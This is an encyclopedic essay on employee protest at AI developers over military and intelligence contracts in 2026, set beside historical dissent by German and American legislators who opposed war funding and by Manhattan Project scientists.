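# Employee dissent at AI developers over military, intelligence and other state security work

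## What employees object to, and the means they have

Employee dissent over security work occurs when people at an AI developer object, openly or privately, to what their company does for armed forces, intelligence services, police or border agencies, or with money from them. It ranges from asking a question at a staff meeting to resigning. At the end of 2026 the subject is relevant to nearly every leading developer in the United States, because nearly all of them supply the US military. In May 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". Anthropic, which makes the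 Claude models, is not on the list. It had asked for assurances against fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), and the company and the department ended up in court.

About 600 Google employees signed a petition against classified military work in April 2026, and in October several people resigned from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, over its military agreements, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. The protesters are a minority, though nobody has a good count. Even In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, which is sympathetic to them, puts them at a small fraction of the workforce, and *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) points to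 some evidence that large AI companies now meet less resistance to military work than before.

What would satisfy employees depends on what they object to. Many object to particular uses, above all mass domestic surveillance and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. A use that a company or its staff say they will not support is called a red line, and a contract could in principle prohibit it. Other employees object to a customer, such as the Israeli military or US immigration enforcement, and want their company to stop serving it. Better contract wording would not satisfy them. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left DeepMind in October 2026, objected to weak oversight and to models that he thought were "not robust enough". Better testing might address part of his objection. Some employees reject military work altogether, as did the Google employees who wrote in 2018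 that their company should stay out of the business of war.

Most AI researchers seem to draw distinctions of this sort. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine-learning researchers about three military applications. On average, they clearly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons (−1.3, a little beyond "somewhat oppose"), were nearly indifferent to working on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (−0.3) and mildly supported working on logistics (0.5). The survey is old, but the pattern matters because the contracts of 2026 tend to cover all three uses together.

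### Kinds of security work

The mildest kind of security work is research funded by a grant from a military or intelligence agency. Researchers are often allowed to publish the results. The funder is known, and the research may not be used for decades. ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, came out of a collaboration between a Pentagon agency and university researchers. Grants are also the easiest kind to refuse, because a researcher can choose not to apply.

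Under a cloud contract, a company rents out storage, computing power and software tools for the customer's own work. The best-known example is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon serve the Israeli government. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), the contract's terms prevent the companies from denying service to specific government bodies or halting it under boycott pressure. The companies had therefore already given up the right to do what protesting employees later demanded.

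An adapted model is one that the developer alters, or builds tools around, for a security customer. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes in fields from logistics to "warfighting". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one document from the same set called for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, so the facts remain in dispute. In either case, whoever makes a model more compliant knows what the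 task is and could decline it.

Classified deployment means running a model on secret government networks, where the supplier's staff normally cannot see how it is used. Work on such networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until he resigned over its Pentagon contract, explains why staff lack access in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). Networks at this level must stay isolated from commercial cloud infrastructure, so he guesses that Google installs servers inside the government's own data centre with no connection back to the company. A developer ordinarily catches misuse by scanning incoming requests, but under this arrangement it would not receive them.

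### "Any lawful use"

An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, without further limits from the supplier. According to Turner, a Pentagon memo of January 2026 gave all AI contractors 180 days to accept such terms. Supporters of the clause argue that legislatures and courts already decide what armed forces may do, and that a software company has no business adding its own rules. Critics say the law lags behind the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current law leaves room for mass surveillance through commercial data sets, as reported in The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

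Another issue is who decides what is lawful. Newsmax reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. On a classified network, the supplier cannot check that judgement.

Some companies have attached limits to such a clause. OpenAI says its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A limit's value depends on whether its wording binds the customer and whether anyone outside the customer can see a breach. Turner considers the equivalent passage in Google's contract unenforceable because it only states what the Pentagon "should not" do.

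### Why an engineer may not know what her work serves

A general-purpose model has no separate military part, so an engineer who makes it faster or better at reading images improves it for every customer, including the military. Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Hossam Nasr, who worked on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, told In These Times that he had not known his work contributed to Israeli military operations.

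The division of labour makes this worse. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews with engineers suggesting that people who build one component of a system tend to feel responsible only for that component. Others have to infer the rest. One engineer told Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, that he and his colleagues had concluded from what a telecoms device did and who was buying it that its main use was tracking by the National Security Agency.

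Turner argues that a company that gives up the ability to know how its model is used cannot later plead ignorance, and neither can its senior staff. One can object that this standard would also condemn chip designers and compiler writers, who improve tools that armies use, and so gives an individual engineer little guidance. The argument is stronger against those who choose the contract terms than against those who only improve the model.

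### Voice and exit

The usual terms for what a dissatisfied employee can do come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. People can stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. He restates the distinction in *Exit, Voice, and the State*. Exit is all or nothing, while voice ranges "from faint grumbling to violent protest", a line quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*.

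In a later article, *Exit Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had at first treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice and voice as requiring a large one. That describes a shopper changing brands better than it describes an employee. An employee loses little by asking a question, but if she leaves she loses her salary and, if she is a foreign worker, sometimes the right to stay in the country. Widder and colleagues found that money worries and immigration status both limited what engineers felt able to do.

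The easiest way for employees to object is to ask a question, either to a manager or at a staff meeting. This can bring out a fact or put an executive on record, but nobody has to answer. Turner emailed the heads of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud about contracts with immigration agencies, and none of them replied. An internal post also shows colleagues how many others agree. When Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel in February 2026, over 125 people reacted with a heart, and he then approached them privately about a petition.

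A petition puts employees' names to a shared demand. Signing it doesn't commit them to any further action, so management can wait it out. Who signs may matter as much as how many sign. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that about 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents openly signed the April 2026 letter at Google.

An employee can ask to be reassigned, but this does not stop the work she objects to. Reassignment may settle her conscience, and the company loses little if a colleague can take over. This option also requires a separate military task that she can leave, whereas Liguori was already working on power grids.

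Refusing a task is open disobedience, and its effect depends on how easily the employer can find someone else to do the job and how much the refusal calls into question. Widder and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 software practitioners and found that concerns about bugs could be warmly welcomed, while those about an organisation's central purpose were much harder to resolve. An engineer at a payday lender imagined telling the founders that he would leave unless they shut down, and expected them to let him go. Military concerns were the largest group in the survey, with 17 respondents, and the researchers use them as a leading example of objections to an organisation's purpose. The participants volunteered, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how common such concerns are.

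Employees who strike together are harder to replace than one who stops work alone. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) records that 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day in November 2018, over sexual harassment rather than state security work, and that this helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. But a strike takes time to organise. With no strike to join, Liguori stopped work by herself in April 2026, using sick leave and holiday. She later said that the staff should have gone on strike, HR NEWS reported in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

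A leak takes the objection outside the company and can end secrecy in a day. It can also inform colleagues. Some of the Google engineers who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, first learned of their company's part in it from news reports. But the leaker cannot control what happens next, and she will probably lose her job if the company identifies her. If the material is classified, she risks prison. Turner avoided journalists throughout his campaign because he wanted change from the inside.

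Resignation ends the employee's own part in the work, but how much pressure it puts on the company depends on who leaves. Turner thought that losing 100 ordinary research engineers would do Google little harm, unlike losing a few people it could hardly replace. Resignations also hurt the employees who remain, since those who leave on principle are often the ones who argued hardest. Hirschman (1994), in *Exit voice loyalty*, wrote of voice "fatally weakened" by the exit of the most valuable members. Employees can speak out as they leave, as Liguori did in a letter to her colleagues explaining why she was going, but a contract may restrict what they can say. Some DeepMind staff in Britain had signed clauses that barred them from criticising Google for life. After two leavers drew attention to the clauses in October 2026, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce them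 against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

This ranking of acts by their consequences for employees is only approximate, because those consequences depend largely on the employer and partly on the law. Microsoft dismissed Nasr by telephone the day after he helped to organise a vigil on its campus for the dead in Gaza, although a vigil is a milder act than a strike.

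### What a declared security emergency changes

A declared security emergency is a war, attack or threat that a government formally invokes to claim special powers or special loyalty. It makes most forms of dissent harder. The government may gain powers over the company that prevent management from granting what staff ask for. More of the work becomes secret, so employees have to argue about contracts they cannot read. Officials also treat disputes about terms as questions of loyalty, and employees who would have signed a petition in peacetime must consider whether they will seem to be helping the enemy.

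Employees also have little time to act. Newer AI suppliers say the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret networks in under three months, down from 18 or more, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Internal deliberation is slower. When Turner offered DeepMind's policy staff a detailed proposal for contract limits, some told him not to expect an answer for months.

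War can also turn employees into objectors. In These Times reports that organising among technology workers grew significantly after Israel's offensive in Gaza began in 2023, because the offensive raised the stakes for employees who worried about their own complicity. A government can also apply much of the pressure without a formal declaration. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline, for example, was a procurement rule.

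The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, is one of two American legal instruments that can turn pressure into something closer to compulsion. It lets the President require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other business, even without a declared emergency. Its priority power expressly excludes employment contracts, so an order under it could not stop an engineer from quitting. It is contested whether such an order could make a developer retrain a model without its safeguards, as opposed to delivering an existing product sooner.

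A supply-chain-risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers security systems, and it bars that supplier from some or all defence work. It is meant to prevent sabotage by foreign adversaries. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic, an American company, and gave the military and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Turner, Hegseth first claimed that military contractors had to drop Claude entirely, then narrowed the claim to their use of it in military contracts. A company that turned down a defence contract used to lose only that contract. If the government can also scare off its commercial customers, employees who ask their company to refuse such work are asking it to risk much more of its business.

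### Why votes in parliaments are useful evidence

AI companies have existed through few wars, so evidence on how objectors fare in an emergency has to come partly from elsewhere. Parliamentary votes on war funding and war powers are useful because, in a roll-call vote, clerks record each member's position by name, on a fixed text and a known date, so nobody can later invent or deny a dissent. The penalties are also visible, and include party discipline, expulsion, defeat at the next election and occasionally prison. Historians can follow dissenters for decades to see whether the punishment lasted and whether colleagues came to agree with them.

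Dissent inside companies is much less well documented. Turner's petition, with about 250 signatures, was private, and people outside Google know of it only because the New York Times reported it and he later wrote about it. An employee who quietly avoids a project leaves no record.

Legislators who dissent differ from employees who do so in both standing and leverage. A legislator has a vote and a mandate to use it. Many also have legal immunity for what they say in the chamber, and a party leader usually cannot remove them from their seats before an election. An employee has no vote on the contract, and her employer may be able to dismiss her the same day. But she may have more leverage, because an engineer who refuses withholds work that the project needs, while a lone vote against a large majority does not reduce the war effort. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*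 cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's view that scarce talent has given AI workers real bargaining power. Parliamentary votes are therefore a better guide to the pressure dissenters face than to what an engineer's refusal can achieve.

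## Legislators who voted against war funding and war powers, 1914 to 2001

### Germany, 1914 to 1917

When the First World War began, the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) was the largest party in the Reichstag, the national parliament, with 110 of its 397 seats, but it was still an outsider. Matthias and Pikart (1966), in *Die Reichstagsfraktion der deutschen Sozialdemokratie 1898 bis 1918*, write that SPD deputies used to leave the chamber when the others cheered the Kaiser. In May 1914 they stayed but remained seated. On 4 August they stood, after the other parties had agreed to cheer "Kaiser, people and fatherland" rather than the Kaiser alone.

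That day the government asked the Reichstag for war credits, the loans to pay for the war. The SPD deputies had settled their position in private the day before, by 78 votes to 14, according to 1914-1918-online's *Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD)* (2015). They had had little time to decide, as the government had proclaimed a state of war only on 31 July. A state of siege followed on 1 August, with press censorship and limits on meetings.

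The majority had reasons beyond patriotism. Socialists had long accepted national defence, and most of the deputies believed that Germany was defending itself against Tsarist Russia. That belief rested on a falsehood, since Germany had declared war first. The historian Niemann quotes Eduard Bernstein, one of the party's best-known thinkers, later admitting that the deputies had been duped. The majority also feared that the state would suppress the party if they refused, and hoped for political recognition if they agreed. But their declaration, printed in English in Haase's *The Socialists Support the War* (1914), set the condition that the war must end once Germany was secure and its opponents were ready for peace.

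The party expected a minority to submit to the majority's decision, so every SPD deputy in the chamber voted for the credits. Hugo Haase, one of the party's two chairmen, was among the fourteen who had voted no in private the day before. According to a note in Haase's *Stellungnahme der SPD-Reichstagsfraktion* (1914), the majority made him publicly read out its declaration defending the credits.

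Luban, in *Der Kampf der Berliner SPD-Basis im ersten Kriegsjahr gegen die Kriegskreditbewilligung*, describes how the unanimous vote affected other opponents of the war. Most party members did not learn at first that anyone had objected, and the censors kept criticism out of the newspapers. On 5 August the circle around Rosa Luxemburg, a leader of the party's left, sent 300 telegrams asking known left-wingers to join a protest. Nobody agreed, not even Karl Liebknecht, a deputy who privately opposed the war. The vote does not explain all of this, because the outbreak of war had stunned people and the army had called up almost half of the party's Berlin officials. But anyone who received a telegram had just seen the whole party vote for war funding and could not know that about one deputy in seven disagreed.

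Historians still dispute how many ordinary members the fourteen spoke for. Luban contrasts Susanne Miller, who held that the vote matched the mood of the great majority of members, with Wolfgang Kruse, who found workers much less enthusiastic about the war. Luban's own evidence from Berlin is mixed. The police reported flags all over the working-class districts, but from late September party activists were attacking the deputies' policy at meetings.

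The government had to keep asking for more money, and the SPD deputies voted among themselves each time. The opposition grew at every vote, according to the counts given by 1914-1918-online.

| Internal vote of SPD deputies | For | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1914 | 78 | 14 | 15% |
| November 1914 | 82 | 17 | 17% |
| March 1915 | 77 | 23 | 23% |
| August 1915 | 72 | 36 | 33% |
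| December 1915 | 66 | 44 | 40% |

Karl Liebknecht was the first to break party discipline, casting the only vote against war credits in the Reichstag on 2 December 1914, although seventeen deputies had objected in private. 1914-1918-online's *Liebknecht, Karl Paul August Friedrich* (2016) attributes his change of mind to the German army's conduct in Belgium and France and to severe criticism from party members in his constituency. His written statement called the conflict an imperialist war for control of world markets and protested against the violation of Belgian neutrality, but supported money to relieve soldiers and the wounded. The Reichstag suppressed the statement and no German paper printed it, according to Justice's *Liebknecht's Protest Against the War Credits* (1914), which took the text from a Swiss newspaper.

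In February 1915 Karl Liebknecht's Social Democratic colleagues in the Reichstag passed a resolution condemning him for voting against war credits. They also confirmed that a deputy who could not in good conscience vote yes could leave before the vote. Objectors who left avoided voting for the credits in public, but their opposition was not counted in the tally.

The minority grew partly through party meetings and the reading evenings of socialist women, where opponents of the war argued their case because they could not publish it. Local officials in one Berlin district also copied anti-war texts and posted them to several hundred people. By February 1915 Berlin's police president was warning that the agitation was gradually turning the active part of the city's SPD against the national cause. The minority gained a new argument as the war changed. In June 1915 Bernstein, Kautsky and Haase,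 in *Opposition within the SPD* (1915), called on the party to oppose plans for annexing foreign territory. The declaration of August 1914 had rejected a war of conquest, so when further credits came to a vote, a deputy could oppose them without admitting that his first vote had been wrong.

On 21 December 1915 twenty SPD deputies voted against war funding in public, fewer than half of the 44 who had done so in private. The party's right demanded their expulsion, but the leadership refused. The parliamentary group did expel Liebknecht in early 1916, a day after he had raised the massacre of Armenians by Germany's Ottoman ally. In March the group decided by 44 votes to 36 to accept an emergency budget. Haase spoke against it in the Reichstag and the minority voted no. Eighteen deputies then formed a separate group, which in April 1917 became the core of a new party, the Independent Social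 Democrats. Bernstein and Karl Kautsky, who had been on opposite sides of the SPD's pre-war dispute over revolution and reform, both joined the new party.

The minority never blocked a war credit, and Liebknecht was severely punished for his opposition. In 1915 the army conscripted him into a labour unit, sent him to the Eastern Front, where he helped to clear away bodies, and barred him from political activity outside parliament. After he spoke against the war in central Berlin on 1 May 1916, he lost his seat and was sentenced to four years and one month in prison. An amnesty freed him in October 1918. Counter-revolutionaries murdered him in January 1919, after he had supported an armed uprising, so his murder should not be counted as a penalty for his vote.

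### Jeannette Rankin, 1917 and 1941

Jeannette Rankin of Montana, a Republican and the first woman elected to the US Congress, took her seat on 2 April 1917. That evening President Woodrow Wilson asked for a declaration of war on Germany, which had begun unrestricted submarine warfare in the Atlantic. Members had three days to consider the request, and the German attacks were public knowledge. The House debated vigorously on 5 April and voted 373 to 50 for war at 3:12 the next morning. The tally sheet described by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center lists the majority leader, Claude Kitchin, among those who voted no.

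Rankin was a pacifist and had told voters so. Other campaigners for women's suffrage begged her to be careful because they feared that a vote against war would harm their cause. She took no part in the debate, which she later regretted, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' biography, *RANKIN, Jeannette*. When the clerk reached her name, she said, "I want to stand by my country, but I cannot vote for war." A Montana newspaper called her a dupe of the Kaiser, although most letters to her office from the state opposed going to war. The main suffrage organisation announced that she had not voted on its behalf.

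Jeannette Rankin left the House after one term, but her vote against war with Germany may not have been the reason. Montana's legislature had replaced the state's two at-large House seats with districts, and hers was heavily Democratic. She had also angered the mining companies by supporting strikers. She ran for the Senate instead and lost the Republican primary by 1,714 votes. By then she had voted for war against Austria-Hungary and was campaigning under the slogan "Win the War First".

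In 1940 Rankin won a House seat again, with 54 percent of the vote and a long record of opposing war. Her position was not eccentric at the time, and as late as the autumn of 1941 Congress only narrowly approved arming merchant ships. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and Congress voted on war the next day, immediately after President Franklin Roosevelt addressed it. During the brief House debate, Rankin tried several times to speak, but the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, ruled her out of order, and colleagues urged her to vote yes or at least abstain. She voted no amid boos, and the resolution passed 388 to 1. Hudiburg notes in *Jeannette Rankin* that even confirmed pacifists supported the war this time.

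Afterwards she hid in a phone booth until police could escort her to her office. Her brother, who had paid for her first campaign, wired that Montana was "100 percent against you". Colleagues and reporters ignored her for the rest of her term, and she did not run for re-election in 1942.

The majority had its strongest case on this vote. Nobody doubted that Japan had attacked deliberately, and Japanese forces were advancing across the Pacific while Congress met. More debate would have revealed nothing to change the decision. Three days later Germany and Italy declared war on the United States, so a vote for peace could not have kept the country out of the war. Rankin defended her vote by saying that she had kept her campaign pledges. That is a respectable reason for a representative to vote no, but she had made those pledges before the attack, and they are not evidence that the country could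 have stayed at peace.

### Wayne Morse and Ernest Gruening, 1964

In August 1964 the US Navy reported North Vietnamese attacks on its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin on the 2nd and the 4th. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes and asked Congress to approve "all necessary measures" to repel attacks and prevent further aggression. The Senate Historical Office's *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (2023) reports that the text arrived on 5 August and that two Senate committees jointly questioned officials on the 6th for a little more than an hour and a half. The House held no hearing and passed the resolution 416 to 0 after 40 minutes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution*. The Senate passed it 88 to 2 on the 7th. The Senate's historians report an agreement to limit debate to three hours, while the Council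 on Foreign Relations counts eight hours and forty minutes over the two days. Both are short compared with the 13 days the Senate had spent on a similar resolution for the Middle East in 1957.

Wayne Morse, a Democrat from Oregon, knew more than his colleagues because a Pentagon officer had tipped him off that the administration's account was incomplete. At the hearing, he asked whether covert American and South Vietnamese operations might have provoked North Vietnam. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, falsely answered no. McNamara had told Johnson that there was "no question" that a South Vietnamese raid organised by the US military had set off the first attack. The second attack never happened. The destroyer's commander had cabled his doubts about it within hours of reporting it, but the administration kept those doubts from Congress.

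Morse called the resolution "a predated declaration of war", and only Ernest Gruening of Alaska, another Democrat, voted with him. Many who voted for it had doubts. The Republican George Aiken thought the wording too broad and voted yes "with misgivings", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Maurine Neuberger, Morse's fellow senator from Oregon, later said that on foreign policy she did whatever William Fulbright told her. Fulbright, a friend of the President, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and managed the resolution in the Senate. A press report from the time, *Congress Backs President on Southeast Asia Moves; Khanh Sets State of Siege*, noted that opinions on whether the resolution was wise or necessary were more divided than the vote suggested.

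No party rule required these senators to vote together, as one had the German deputies, but an election was three months away, polls showed 85 percent public support for Johnson's response, and members did not want to look weak on communism. Political scientists call such a surge of support for a leader in a crisis a rally effect. It hid dissent about as well as party discipline had, and there was no internal count from which historians could later determine the size of the minority.

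During the Senate debate on the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, Republican John Sherman Cooper asked Fulbright whether it would let the President use force that could lead to war. Fulbright said that he read it that way. His answer does not fit very well with his 1979 statement that he had not expected anyone to use the resolution as authority for a full-scale war. Senators knew how much power they were giving Johnson, but most trusted him not to use it, and they did not know that the facts offered in support of the resolution were unsound.

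More than 150,000 American combat troops were in South Vietnam by the end of 1965, and more than 530,000 by 1968. Fulbright turned against the war and held televised hearings on it from 1966. Congress repealed the resolution in 1971, but the fighting continued because President Richard Nixon claimed other legal authority and Congress kept funding the war until American forces withdrew in 1973.

Like the war credits in the Reichstag, these appropriations required Congress to vote on the war repeatedly. They also made it harder to vote no, because a member who refused money for troops already in the field could expect opponents to accuse him of abandoning them. Members could therefore regret the resolution for years while still voting for the funds.

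Morse and Gruening both lost their seats at the next election, in 1968. These defeats are little evidence that voters punished them for opposing the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, because they came four years after the vote, and Fulbright, who had managed the resolution and later regretted it, also lost his seat in 1974.

### Barbara Lee, 2001

Congress voted on the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The Senate passed it 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1. Barbara Lee, a Democrat from Oakland, California, cast the only vote against it. The House had debated for five hours, according to the journalists Goodman and Moynihan, far longer than in 1941 or 1964.

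The U.S. Congress's *Authorization for Use of Military Force* lets the President, in a single operative sentence, use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those "he determines" planned, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. Congress named no country or organisation and set no end date. An "any lawful use" clause raises the same difficulty when the customer decides what is lawful, because the party given permission also decides what it covers.

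Lee did not oppose all military action. In an interview nine days later, reprinted by Common Dreams (2013), she objected to granting such broad power to any president. She said the resolution had no exit strategy or reporting requirements. She also said it was unnecessary in the short run, because a law Congress passed in 1973, after Vietnam, already let a president use force for 60 days without its approval. In her House speech, she asked members to think through the implications so that events would not "spiral out of control".

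Supporters could reasonably answer that al-Qaeda was a network spread over several countries, and that three days after the attacks nobody could list everyone who had helped it. Under a narrow text, the President might have had to return to Congress every time investigators found another accomplice. That is a good argument for leaving the targets unnamed, but a much weaker one for omitting a date on which Congress would have to vote again.

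Legislators faced intense pressure to vote yes. One congresswoman who was going to miss the vote asked that the Congressional Record show she would have voted yes. The Los Angeles Times's *Storm Greets Lone Dissenter in Vote to Broaden Bush's Powers* (2001) reported that Lee received 20,000 emails in three days, some admiring and some hostile, and that plainclothes police guarded her office. But she kept her seat, and in 2023 she was still in the House and still trying to win back Congress's say over war, according to The Spokesman-Review's *House Democrat Barbara Lee* (2023). Her district, one of the most left-wing in the country, probably protected her better than any rule could have.

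Presidents later used the law well beyond Afghanistan. In 2014 the Obama administration cited it as authority for striking the Islamic State in Syria, but the New York Times rejected that claim in an editorial quoted by The Nation. In 2016 Lee called the law a "blank check for endless war" (Office of Congresswoman Barbara Lee, *15 Years of Endless War*, 2016).

### Were the dissenters right?

Admirers often say that history vindicates people who stand alone, and this holds up fairly well for what Lee argued about the 2001 authorization. She warned that its text was open-ended, and successive administrations read it that way. The Intercept (2016) described her vote as equally prescient and brave, but her argument about the wording does not show whether the United States should have gone to war in Afghanistan.

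Of these legislators, Morse and Gruening, who voted against the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, have the best claim to have been proved right. The evidence for the resolution was partly false, Morse asked about the right thing before the vote, and Congress eventually repealed it. But the repeal took more than six years and did not stop the war.

Liebknecht is harder to judge, because being right about the war credits does not vindicate his views on revolution. He was right that the government had misled his party about the war's origins, and many colleagues later joined him in opposing the credits, but few of them accepted his wider politics. In November 1918 an assembly of Berlin's workers and soldiers rejected his proposals in favour of those of his Social Democratic opponents.

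Jeannette Rankin voted against declaring war in 1917 and again in December 1941, largely from the same conviction. Historians still argue about whether the United States should have entered the war in 1917, but hardly anyone now argues that it should have stayed at peace in 1941. Being vindicated about a war is weak evidence of good judgement, because a person who opposes nearly every war will be right about the bad ones even without examining them more closely than anyone else.

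Public memory of these votes is also selective. Fifty representatives and six senators voted against war in 1917, but, as the National Constitution Center's *Jeannette Rankin's war* (2017) points out, the public remembers only Rankin. Four days after Lee's vote, the Los Angeles Times ran an article suggesting that Rankin had been the only member to oppose either world war, and had to print a correction. Kitchin, who led the majority party in the House and also voted against war in 1917, is almost forgotten. So are the many members who voted against arming merchant ships in the autumn of 1941, a few weeks before Pearl Harbor made their position untenable.

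The four episodes here suffer from the same bias, since they are famous partly because of how the wars turned out. A fair test would measure how often the minority was right across every vote on war in several parliaments, including votes on wars that went well. Without such a test, we can infer very little about whether a legislator was right from the fact that she or he stood alone. The reasons a legislator gave at the time are a better guide. Morse asked a factual question that officials could have answered truthfully, and Lee named provisions that the text lacked. Their colleagues could have checked both points before voting.

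## Scientists who objected to the atomic bomb and to missile defence research

Two American cases give some idea of how much leverage scientists have when they object to a weapon. In 1944 and 1945 some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, objected to continuing the work or to using the bomb on Japan. In 1985 and 1986 thousands of university physicists and engineers refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which critics called "Star Wars". The Manhattan Project scientists worked under military secrecy and could not object in public, whereas the academics of the 1980s could hold press conferences, and most of them could turn down SDI money without leaving their jobs.

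### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The US Army spread the bomb project over several sites. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked out how to run a nuclear chain reaction and make plutonium. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State produced the material for the bombs, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed them. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist from the University of Liverpool, joined Los Alamos in early 1944 with a British team. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it.

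Joseph Rotblat's doubts began in March 1944. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

When the physicist James Chadwick told the intelligence chief at Los Alamos that Rotblat wanted to leave, the chief produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to fly to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. But the agents had also invented conversations on dates that Rotblat could easily refute, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he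 was leaving, so Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box holding his research notes and letters disappeared on the way to New York, and he never got it back.

Rotblat wrote this some forty years later. He gave the same outline in an interview held by Digital Commonwealth, an online archive, but that is not independent confirmation. If his account is accurate, the army lost one physicist but kept his reasons from influencing anyone else. In Hirschman's terms, he had exit without voice, since colleagues who had also joined because of Germany heard only that he missed his wife.

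Rotblat also explained why others stayed, drawing on conversations before and after he left. The most common reason was curiosity: many scientists wanted to see whether their calculations would come true, and put off any debate until after the first test. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let someone else decide. Rotblat, who had left the project himself, judged his colleagues harshly, and he gave too little weight to the argument about Japan, since the Pacific war was still going on when the German threat disappeared. He was not a pacifist, and he admitted that he could not guarantee he would act differently another time.

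### The Chicago scientists

The largest protest came from the Metallurgical Laboratory, partly because its main task was finished. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that its scientists had more time and distance to reconsider their work than their colleagues at the other sites. Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 2 June, Arthur Compton, the physicist who oversaw the laboratory, briefed its staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the bomb. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, the briefing prompted a burst of activity.

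James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had emigrated from Germany, chaired a committee of seven that wrote its report in about a week. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued against dropping the bomb on a city without demonstrating it first. They reasoned that the United States could not keep the science secret for long, so other countries would build bombs too. They believed that only international control could then prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack would make it harder for the United States to persuade other countries to accept it.

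Four senior scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Interim Committee as its Scientific Panel. They considered and rejected a demonstration of the bomb, writing that they could propose none likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (reprinted in Ptak 2008). A demonstration might have failed, or Japan's leaders might have ignored it, and the army had very few bombs. The official recommendation was to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, on a military target surrounded by homes.

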